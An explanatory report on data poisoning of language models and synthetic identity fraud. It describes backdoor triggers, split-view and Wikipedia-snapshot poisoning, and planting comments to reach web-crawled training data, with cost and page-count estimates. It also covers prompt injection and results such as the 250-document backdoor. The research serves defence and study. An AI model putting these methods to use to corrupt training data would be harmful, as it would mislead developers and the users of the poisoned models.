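# Data Poisoning and Synthetic Identities as Threats to Generative AI Systems

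## What are data poisoning and synthetic identities?

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of material in an artificial intelligence (AI) model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. A synthetic identity is a made-up person's identity, which a fraudster usually assembles from other people's real details and invented ones. Computer scientists have studied poisoning since the mid-2000s, while synthetic identities have mostly troubled banks and other lenders as a form of credit fraud. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, has made both more serious threats. Its developers train it on far more material from strangers than older systems needed, and its users can produce faces, voices and documents that make an invented person look real.

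### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of numerical values, called weights, that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It reads text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. When the model makes a prediction, the algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly to make a similar error less likely.

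Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide model training into stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model a broad grasp of language and many facts, but it only continues text and does not yet answer questions reliably. The model is then fine-tuned on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

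Developers then train the model on human preferences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its model produces several responses to one prompt and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In the usual version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use such judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

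Training adjusts a model's weights by the same rule whether an example comes from an encyclopedia or a saboteur, so it matters a good deal who can add material at each stage.

Almost anyone with a web page can get text into pretraining data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. At roughly three words per four tokens, a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need over 50,000 years to read it all. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, and private collections from third parties.

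OpenAI lists other sources of training data: interactions by users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (subject to their privacy settings), tasks written by vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, has a similar list but adds datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers and AI researchers share their work, and the chats of users who press a feedback button or agree to share their data.

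The later stages are harder to contribute to, since a contributor needs at least an account and often a contract. But they use much less data, so one person's contribution makes up a larger share of it.

### What poisoners aim at

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. It treats tampering with the model itself as a separate attack, called model poisoning. Usage is looser in the research literature. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include attacks that also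 change the training procedure and give the victim a finished, compromised model. The difference matters for judging how realistic an attack is, because someone who can only add text to a dataset has much less power than someone who runs the training.

The crudest poisoning attacks try to make the model perform badly at everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it denies other people the use of the system. A simple method is to mislabel training examples, such as by labeling a dangerous file "harmless". The attacker may have to corrupt a large share of the data, and the attack is usually noticeable because the model's ordinary test scores fall, so it has little appeal for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

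A subtler attacker tries to change what the model asserts or favours on one subject and leaves the rest alone. Vassilev and colleagues use the term targeted poisoning, which comes from the study of classifiers (programs that sort things into categories), where it means causing wrong answers on a few chosen items. In a language model, the target can be a whole topic. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which the poisoner selects examples by subject, such as everything about political issues, and changes the answers. The attacker then needs no access to the model once it is in use, because ordinary users get the slanted reply when they ask ordinary questions. Vassilev and colleagues regard targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. Slanted opinions pose a further problem because there is no answer key to check them against. A firm that fills the web with praise for its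 own products may also tilt a model without meaning to, but this is poisoning rather than marketing only if the firm intends to affect training.

The third aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a word or phrase. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, list others, ranging from faint visual patterns in images to whole sentences and styles of writing.

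Suppose a firm fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from volunteers. One volunteer submits 100 pairs in which the question contains the odd phrase "copper teapot" and the answer, otherwise sound, ends with a remark about otters. Neither appears anywhere else in the data. Because the phrase is the best available predictor of the remark, training adjusts the model's weights so that the phrase triggers it. Training also makes the remark less likely on ordinary questions, where it would always be a wrong prediction. The firm then tests the assistant on a thousand ordinary questions and finds nothing wrong, but the assistant still mentions otters when a user types "copper teapot".

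The otter example is harmless, but the same mechanism can cause harm. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a trigger made a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and other work that led coding assistants to suggest insecure code.

Fendley and colleagues write a training example as a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the output that the model should learn. The attacker chooses some of the pairs and replaces each with (T(x), L(y)), where T adds the trigger and L changes the output. In the kitchen example, T inserts the teapot and L adds the otters. For a slanted belief that needs no trigger, T leaves the input unchanged.

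Researchers report the result mainly as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. If the model mentions otters in its answers to 190 of 200 questions containing the teapot phrase, the rate is 95%. They also need to measure clean performance, which is how well the poisoned model does on inputs without the trigger. A model that mentioned otters in every answer would score 100% on attack success, but its owners would soon notice and withdraw it. A good backdoor therefore has to score high on both measures. Researchers have planted one with only 250 poisoned documents.

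### Two attacks that resemble poisoning

News reports often use "poisoning" for attacks that don't alter the training data. The most common is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads after it has been trained. The attacker may type the instructions directly or leave them in a document or web page that the system will read. A job applicant, for example, might hide a line in a CV telling any AI system to rank the candidate first. Vassilev and colleagues explain that prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, a weakness they compare to the one behind decades of attacks on databases.

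An attacker can also mislead a chatbot through the material it looks up. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search the web or a store of documents and give the results to the model along with the user's question. A false page that ranks well in the search can produce a false answer, even if the page contains no hidden instructions. Some researchers call this "knowledge poisoning", which makes the terminology more confusing.

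In both cases the weights don't change, so if the site's owner takes the page down, the next answer can't draw on it. Poison absorbed during training stays in the weights of every copy of the model, even after the page is gone, until someone retrains or repairs it. A rough test for a suspicious answer is to ask again with search turned off and nothing else in the prompt. If the behaviour persists, the cause probably lies in training, though it may still be an honest error in the data and not an attack. A single web page can be used in all of these ways, since a chatbot may retrieve it today and a crawler may collect it for next year's model.

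### Invented people

In 2020, the US Federal Reserve convened 12 fraud experts to define synthetic identity fraud, because firms were using different definitions and so counting different things. The group's definition is now the most widely cited. *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as combining pieces of identifying information to "fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest personal or financial gain. Adoption of the definition is voluntary, and it has no legal force.

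The experts sorted the elements of a synthetic identity into two groups. Primary elements, such as a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number (which Americans use as a general identifier), together usually identify one person. Supplemental elements, such as an address, a phone number, an email account or traces of online activity, make an identity more convincing but cannot establish one. A fraudster might combine a stolen Social Security number with an invented name and birth date, then add a working phone number.

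People create synthetic identities for different reasons. Some want to escape a bad credit record, or to get a job, flat or bank account that they cannot get under their own details, and they intend to pay their bills. Others plan to borrow without repaying, or need an account for laundering money. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* therefore distinguishes creating an identity from committing fraud with it. This distinction is also useful outside banking, because an invented person can open an account with an AI company.

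Synthetic identity fraud differs from identity theft, in which a thief poses as a real person and runs up debts that the victim eventually discovers and disputes. A synthetic identity may contain a real person's identification number, and that person can suffer for it, but nobody by the name on the account exists to dispute the debt. Lenders may therefore mistake the loss for an ordinary bad debt. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* mentions cases that institutions may have recorded as credit losses. Impersonation, by contrast, depends on the target recognising the person being imitated. A criminal who clones a finance director's voice to order a payment needs the clerk to believe that the director is speaking. A deepfake is an image, voice recording or video that AI has made or altered to show something false. It can be used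 for impersonation, by copying a known face, or for a synthetic identity, by supplying a face that belongs to nobody.

The main barrier to identity fraud is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which a bank or similar firm must make before it opens an account. The check is meant to tie the account to a real person whom the authorities can find, so the firm can turn away people barred by law and help investigators trace dirty money. The firm must establish that the person exists and that the applicant is that person. A thief with stolen papers impersonates a real person, whereas the maker of a synthetic identity exploits the more basic assumption that the person on record exists.

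### A short history, and the connection

Both practices are older than generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008 others fed a spam filter junk messages full of words from legitimate mail, until it began to block legitimate mail too. BadNets, the first modern backdoor attack, followed in 2017. An image classifier trained on some images with a small patch learned to give the attacker's label to anything that carried the patch. Synthetic identities did not require AI. In 2019 the trade news site Biometric Update reported on a Federal Reserve white paper that described how fraudsters apply for credit under an invented name until a lender agrees, build up a good record, then spend the full amount and disappear. Generative tools have since automated part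 of this work, and services such as OnlyFake have sold computer-generated pictures of identity documents.

Data poisoning and synthetic identities both exploit systems whose operators accept material from strangers and judge it by how it looks, because they have no reliable record of where it came from. This is how a plausible paragraph can get into a training set and a plausible but fake driving licence can get through an application process.

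Synthetic identities can also aid data poisoning more directly. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers may deliberately gather fine-tuning examples and human feedback from large numbers of people. Limiting how much each contributor can submit protects the model only as long as each account represents one person, because someone with a hundred invented identities can submit a hundred times as much. Fake accounts also serve other attacks on AI systems. But the two threats overlap only partly, since anyone can put a poisoned page on the open web without giving a name, and most of the uses on the Federal Reserve's list have nothing to do with AI models. Invented contributors matter most in the later stages of training, where developers take material from account holders and hired workers.

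## How does poisoned text get into a training set?

Text that an attacker puts on the web reaches a training set only if a crawler visits the page, a program extracts the text from the page's code, and the page passes filters that discard most of what the crawler collects. For years, poisoning researchers mostly skipped these steps and assumed that the attacker could already change the training data.

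### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an attacker to get that access. One exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with a caption for each. Storing and republishing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright, so users download them from the original sites. Some of those sites have since closed, and anyone can buy a lapsed domain name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who later download from it see different content.

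*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates the cost of buying lapsed domains that host the images in ten datasets. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day of its release in August 2022. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

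To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered every request with a "not found" error. They tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. An attacker can't change the captions, so they picked 1,000 captions that already contained the label they wanted, such as "apple", and replaced the matching images with an unrelated picture. Although this changed only 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it gave the picture the intended wrong label for six of the ten labels they tried.

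The other attack targets Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article to within about an hour. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied, leaving editors little time to remove the change. Roughly a third of the edits that editors undo stay up for more than an hour. Without editing any articles themselves, the researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy,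 which makes the timing easier to predict. These estimates ignore bans and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would poison far fewer articles.

Both attacks have fairly simple defences. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. The downloading program can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. But websites often resize and recompress images, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would have discarded most of the usable data. The maintainers of LAION-400M made checking optional for this reason. One group of reviewers objected that the attack works only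 where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted their paper.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit (1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.9). Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and add moderators' corrections before releasing it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, cut its snapshots from two a month to one in January 2026. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a notice on its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, describes the cut as part of a move to a new export system and doesn't mention poisoning.

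Neither defence works for Common Crawl, because nobody has trusted originals to compare its pages with and no moderators review them. Common Crawl is also a far larger source of training data than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, the training set for the open language model Olmo 3, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents and Wikipedia only 0.067%.

### Comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections as a way into this larger supply, because they let outsiders put text on pages they don't own. The imagined attacker has a program that posts comments in bulk, but has no access to the model or its training data and doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect. Most comments will therefore be wasted, and the question is how many the attacker needs.

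Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an attacker can place text on the page. P(captured) is the chance that the injected text survives the crawl and the conversion to plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that a captured page passes the developer's filters.

To estimate P(injectable), they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4%. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) puts the whole archive at 2.16 billion pages, so at that rate about 73 million would have comments.

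P(captured) depends largely on the extractor, a program that is meant to remove the menus, buttons and styling from a web page's code and keep only the readable text. Graf and colleagues took archived copies of pages, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran them through Resiliparse, the extractor used to build Dolma 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They also posted comments on private test sites running WordPress, the most common publishing software, to confirm that such text ends up in the code that a crawler saves.

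The filters remove far more. Rule-based filters let through 28.8%, dropping pages that come from blocked sites or are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier and a check for common English words pass 40.4% of those. Finally, a quality classifier scores each remaining page against a threshold for its topic, and 47.1% pass. Together the filters let through 5.5% (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Graf and colleagues also ran a deduplication step, but it made no difference.

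The table follows a million crawled pages through the process, supposing that the attacker comments wherever possible.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | – | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

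The overall rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its stage-by-stage figures multiply to 0.13%.) To get 250 documents into the training set, the number that has sufficed to plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who found suitable pages beforehand would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider even 190,000 attempts within reach of automated tools.

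The filters remove most poisoned pages, but rarely because of the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, the rules remove 76% of all web pages. The filters score whole pages, and a 37-word comment is a small part of most pages. They also don't check facts. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia comfortably passed the quality filter.

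This also means an attacker can't do much to improve the odds by choosing better words. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it which versions had got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Choosing better pages might work, since attackers can study the sources and filters that developers of open models publish. Graf and colleagues worry most about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training text.

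### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that buying ads doesn't work as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites through an automated exchange without asking their owners. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts inside, but an automated ad appears only when a script in the visitor's browser runs an auction for the slot. Of more than a million ad slots in archived pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

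Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but three-quarters of them held a frame from another website, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% contained readable text, which was either Google's suggestions of related topics or stray computer code. None of it came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other ads that a publisher places itself, and these may well end up in the crawled text.

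The same limitation can stop a crawler from capturing articles that propagandists publish on their own sites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) is an audit of Common Crawl by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. It found that the archived pages of a pro-Chinese network were missing their article text because the pages loaded it by script. Paid press releases on the same sites didn't load their text that way, and the crawler archived them in full.

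Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They planted four kinds of poison from earlier research, each in about 260 to 310 documents, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Poison that depended on exact characters almost disappeared. Random text meant to teach a model to produce gibberish when a trigger appears survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%.

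For poison that taught a model to answer harmful requests, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's products are better than a rival's survived in 65.3%.

A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so a false claim in fluent English survives it. Rewriting therefore looks like a useful defence against backdoors but a weak one against slanted beliefs. If a developer trained only on paraphrases, an attacker who relied on a trigger like the one in this test would need about 15 times as many pages, or nearly 3 million. Someone spreading a slanted claim would need only about 1.5 times as many. The developer would lose this protection by also training on the original pages.

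### How reliable is the estimate?

The 0.13% comes from a simulation of one data pipeline, and its weakest part is probably P(injectable). Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites because they might have harmed the sites or their users. They used the comments in a page's code to infer that it was open to the attacker, and they acknowledge that a site may have protections against bots that the code doesn't show. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without one. If an attacker could use only that fraction of pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of pages to try would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000.

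That correction is uncertain, because the two counts are hard to reconcile. The larger count covers 100 of the archive's 100,000 files. If those files are of average size, they hold about 2.2 million pages in total, and comment software would be present on 17% of pages rather than 3.4%. Pages that accept comments without an account would then make up about 4% of the crawl, and the original estimate would be about right before any allowance for anti-bot protection.

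The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl collected. An attacker posting today doesn't know which pages the next crawl will include, so some comments will be on pages that the crawler never revisits. But a comment that nobody deletes could be collected in any later crawl.

Other developers' pipelines may give quite different results, since leading AI companies may crawl different pages and filter them differently. Even the choice of text-extraction software has a large effect. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same crawl and filtered each version in the same way. Of the pages that passed the filter with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. A comment that gets into one company's training set could therefore easily miss another's, which makes a particular model harder to target but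 gives the attacker several chances to reach some model.

### Countermeasures before and during collection

Graf and colleagues propose several defences but did not test them. Developers could handle comments separately from the rest of the page, by dropping them or filtering them more strictly. Existing tools partly support this. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, and Trafilatura, another popular extractor, has an option to include or exclude comments. Dropping every comment would also remove corrections and answers to technical questions that a developer may want. A milder option would be to give less weight to pages that let people post without an account.

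Developers could also compare successive crawls and flag pages with new comments. On its own, this check would flag every active discussion, so they would probably need to combine it with a search for the same claim appearing on many unrelated pages at once. The check also requires an earlier copy of each page, and 36% of the pages in the December 2025 archive (783 million of 2.16 billion) came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

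Website owners can stop planted comments before crawlers collect them by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they can post and removing repetitive messages. Many already have reason to do this, because spam annoys their readers. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85% of the pages with comment software, and the default settings on their test sites let anyone comment without an account. Changing those defaults could therefore block comments from people without accounts on many pages at once. This would protect every model trained on those pages, whatever filters its developer used. However, a login requirement stops only attackers who can't get accounts in bulk, and it's a low barrier on a site that asks only for an email address.

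## How much poison does it take, and does the effect last?

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Before it appeared in October 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumed an attacker could poison 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack needs a fixed percentage, the largest models should be the hardest to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents as long as those in the 2025 study.

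### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random points, and trained each version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

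The researchers used a backdoor from Zhang and colleagues that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Someone could use such a backdoor to spoil a chatbot's answers about any web page containing the trigger. The researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

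They measured it with perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, each calculated from the tokens before it, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged the text to be visibly degraded if the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50.

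The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is more than the recipe suggests, perhaps because the models split the gibberish into smaller pieces. At that average, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

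The timing supports the same conclusion. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the backdoor appeared about 20% to 25% of the way through training in the 500-document runs, after the models had trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the 250-document runs, it appeared 45% to 75% of the way through, after roughly 110 to 190 poisoned documents. By then, these models had trained on two or three times as much clean text as those in the 500-document runs, but had needed only slightly more poisoned documents.

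Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of the documents, so it is unclear how many pages an attacker would have to comment on. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged only about 50 tokens. If the effect depends on how often the trigger appears in training, 250 comments might be enough, and the attacker would have to try 190,000 pages. If it depends on the amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments to reach 420,000 tokens and would have to try some 6.5 million pages.

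### Other backdoors, and poison in fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training the open model Pythia-6.9B from a copy its developers had published from halfway through its training, mixing in passages that switched to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the success rate depended on how many poisoned passages the model had seen.

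In a further test, they started from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. Each copy learned the backdoor from about four batches of purely poisoned text, however much clean text it had already been trained on. (A batch is the group of passages a model processes before each adjustment of its weights.) Each batch held 1,024 passages, so this took about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250. Packing so much poison together probably wasted some of it, since denser batches needed more poisoned passages in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. The number of poisoned passages required seems to stay nearly constant as clean data grows, but it can differ a good deal between attacks.

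They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones. The curve they fitted to the results is:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data. They also trained the German backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

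An attacker would still struggle to predict exactly how many poisoned examples they need, because the number depends on settings that the developer chooses. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. Poison at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning mostly lost its effect as training continued, while poison spread throughout worked best.

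### Why a fixed number might be enough

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also need fewer examples to learn. The two effects could roughly cancel out, though this can't be the whole explanation. When they kept the model the same size and quadrupled its training text, from half the usual amount to double, the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

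Another possible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can train on any amount of it without encountering an example that contradicts the backdoor. For example, training on more encyclopedia articles does not teach a model that "copper teapot" has no connection with otters.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, mathematically analyzed a very simple case, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α and gives them the other class's label. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the trigger must be. If the neuron can only weigh features fixed in advance, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can also learn new features,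 as modern networks do, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4), or about 3.2 times for the same reduction in poison. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features.

The attacker therefore needs a stronger trigger as the poison is diluted, but the increase is much smaller than the dilution. From the smallest to the largest model in the 2025 study, the poisoned share fell about 22-fold. Under the theory, the trigger would need to be 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but Souly and colleagues used the same one throughout. It also isn't clear what the "strength" of a phrase would be. Still, the result helps explain why estimates based on simpler models made backdoors look harder to plant. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that even one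 poisoned example can be enough for linear models and simple neural networks.

### When the percentage matters

If the aim is to make a model worse at everything, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying fractions of the text used in pretraining and measured how much the models' perplexity on clean text rose. If ε is the poisoned fraction and Δ the relative rise, their results roughly fit a power law:

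Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was surprising because it was not a whole number. A well-trained model's weights are at a minimum of the error, where a small change in any direction raises the error only slightly. If a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, the error should rise in proportion to ε².

Their explanation relies on rare, extreme examples that carry a lot of information. In their simplified model, the learner limits how much any one example can influence it. A loose limit keeps more of the genuine information but lets in more of the poison, and under the best compromise the damage follows a fractional power of ε. When the number of quantities to be learned grows in step with the dataset, the damage follows ε^(q/(q+2)), where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. When data is plentiful compared with what there is to learn, it follows ε^(2−2/q).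 With q = 4, cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about 4.6 times in the first case and 32 times in the second, so small doses do relatively more harm when data is scarce.

Some subtler attacks also depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference in innocent-looking fine-tuning answers. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases.

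Slanted beliefs are harder to classify. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included invented questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They set the dose as a percentage of tokens, but the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated because each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

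| Model size (parameters) | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards favoured company (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the percentages differed tenfold. When both models had the same percentage, 0.001%, the smaller shifted by 3.0 points and the larger by 11.1. These are only a few averages from an experiment with a different purpose, but they suggest that the shift in this kind of belief depends on the amount of poison rather than its percentage, at least before fine-tuning.

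These results may differ because the clean data covers some of the poison's targets more than others. Clean text contains nothing about a secret trigger and probably not much about whether Citroën beats Renault for rural driving, but a model learns general fluency from every clean page. If this is right, an attacker would find it much harder to change a model's answers on a subject that thousands of reliable pages discuss.

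### What later training removes

Poison from pretraining may fade during fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether it does. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean, helpful and safe conversations, and trained them with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

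Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts and persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A second trigger made models repeat the text they had received, which could reveal a company's private instructions. All but the smallest poisoned models leaked more of this text than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. The third attack used no trigger and left the models biased towards chosen products and false facts.

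The fourth attack failed to make models answer harmful requests. The trigger still disrupted their output, often making it incoherent, but the models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. Safety training may have blocked the attack because it includes many examples of refusing such requests, while ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to stay coherent after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn coherent harmful responses.

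Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through this later training. They continued pretraining the models with the German backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. Clean training could also help the attacker. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger. More clean text soon corrected this, which made testers less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

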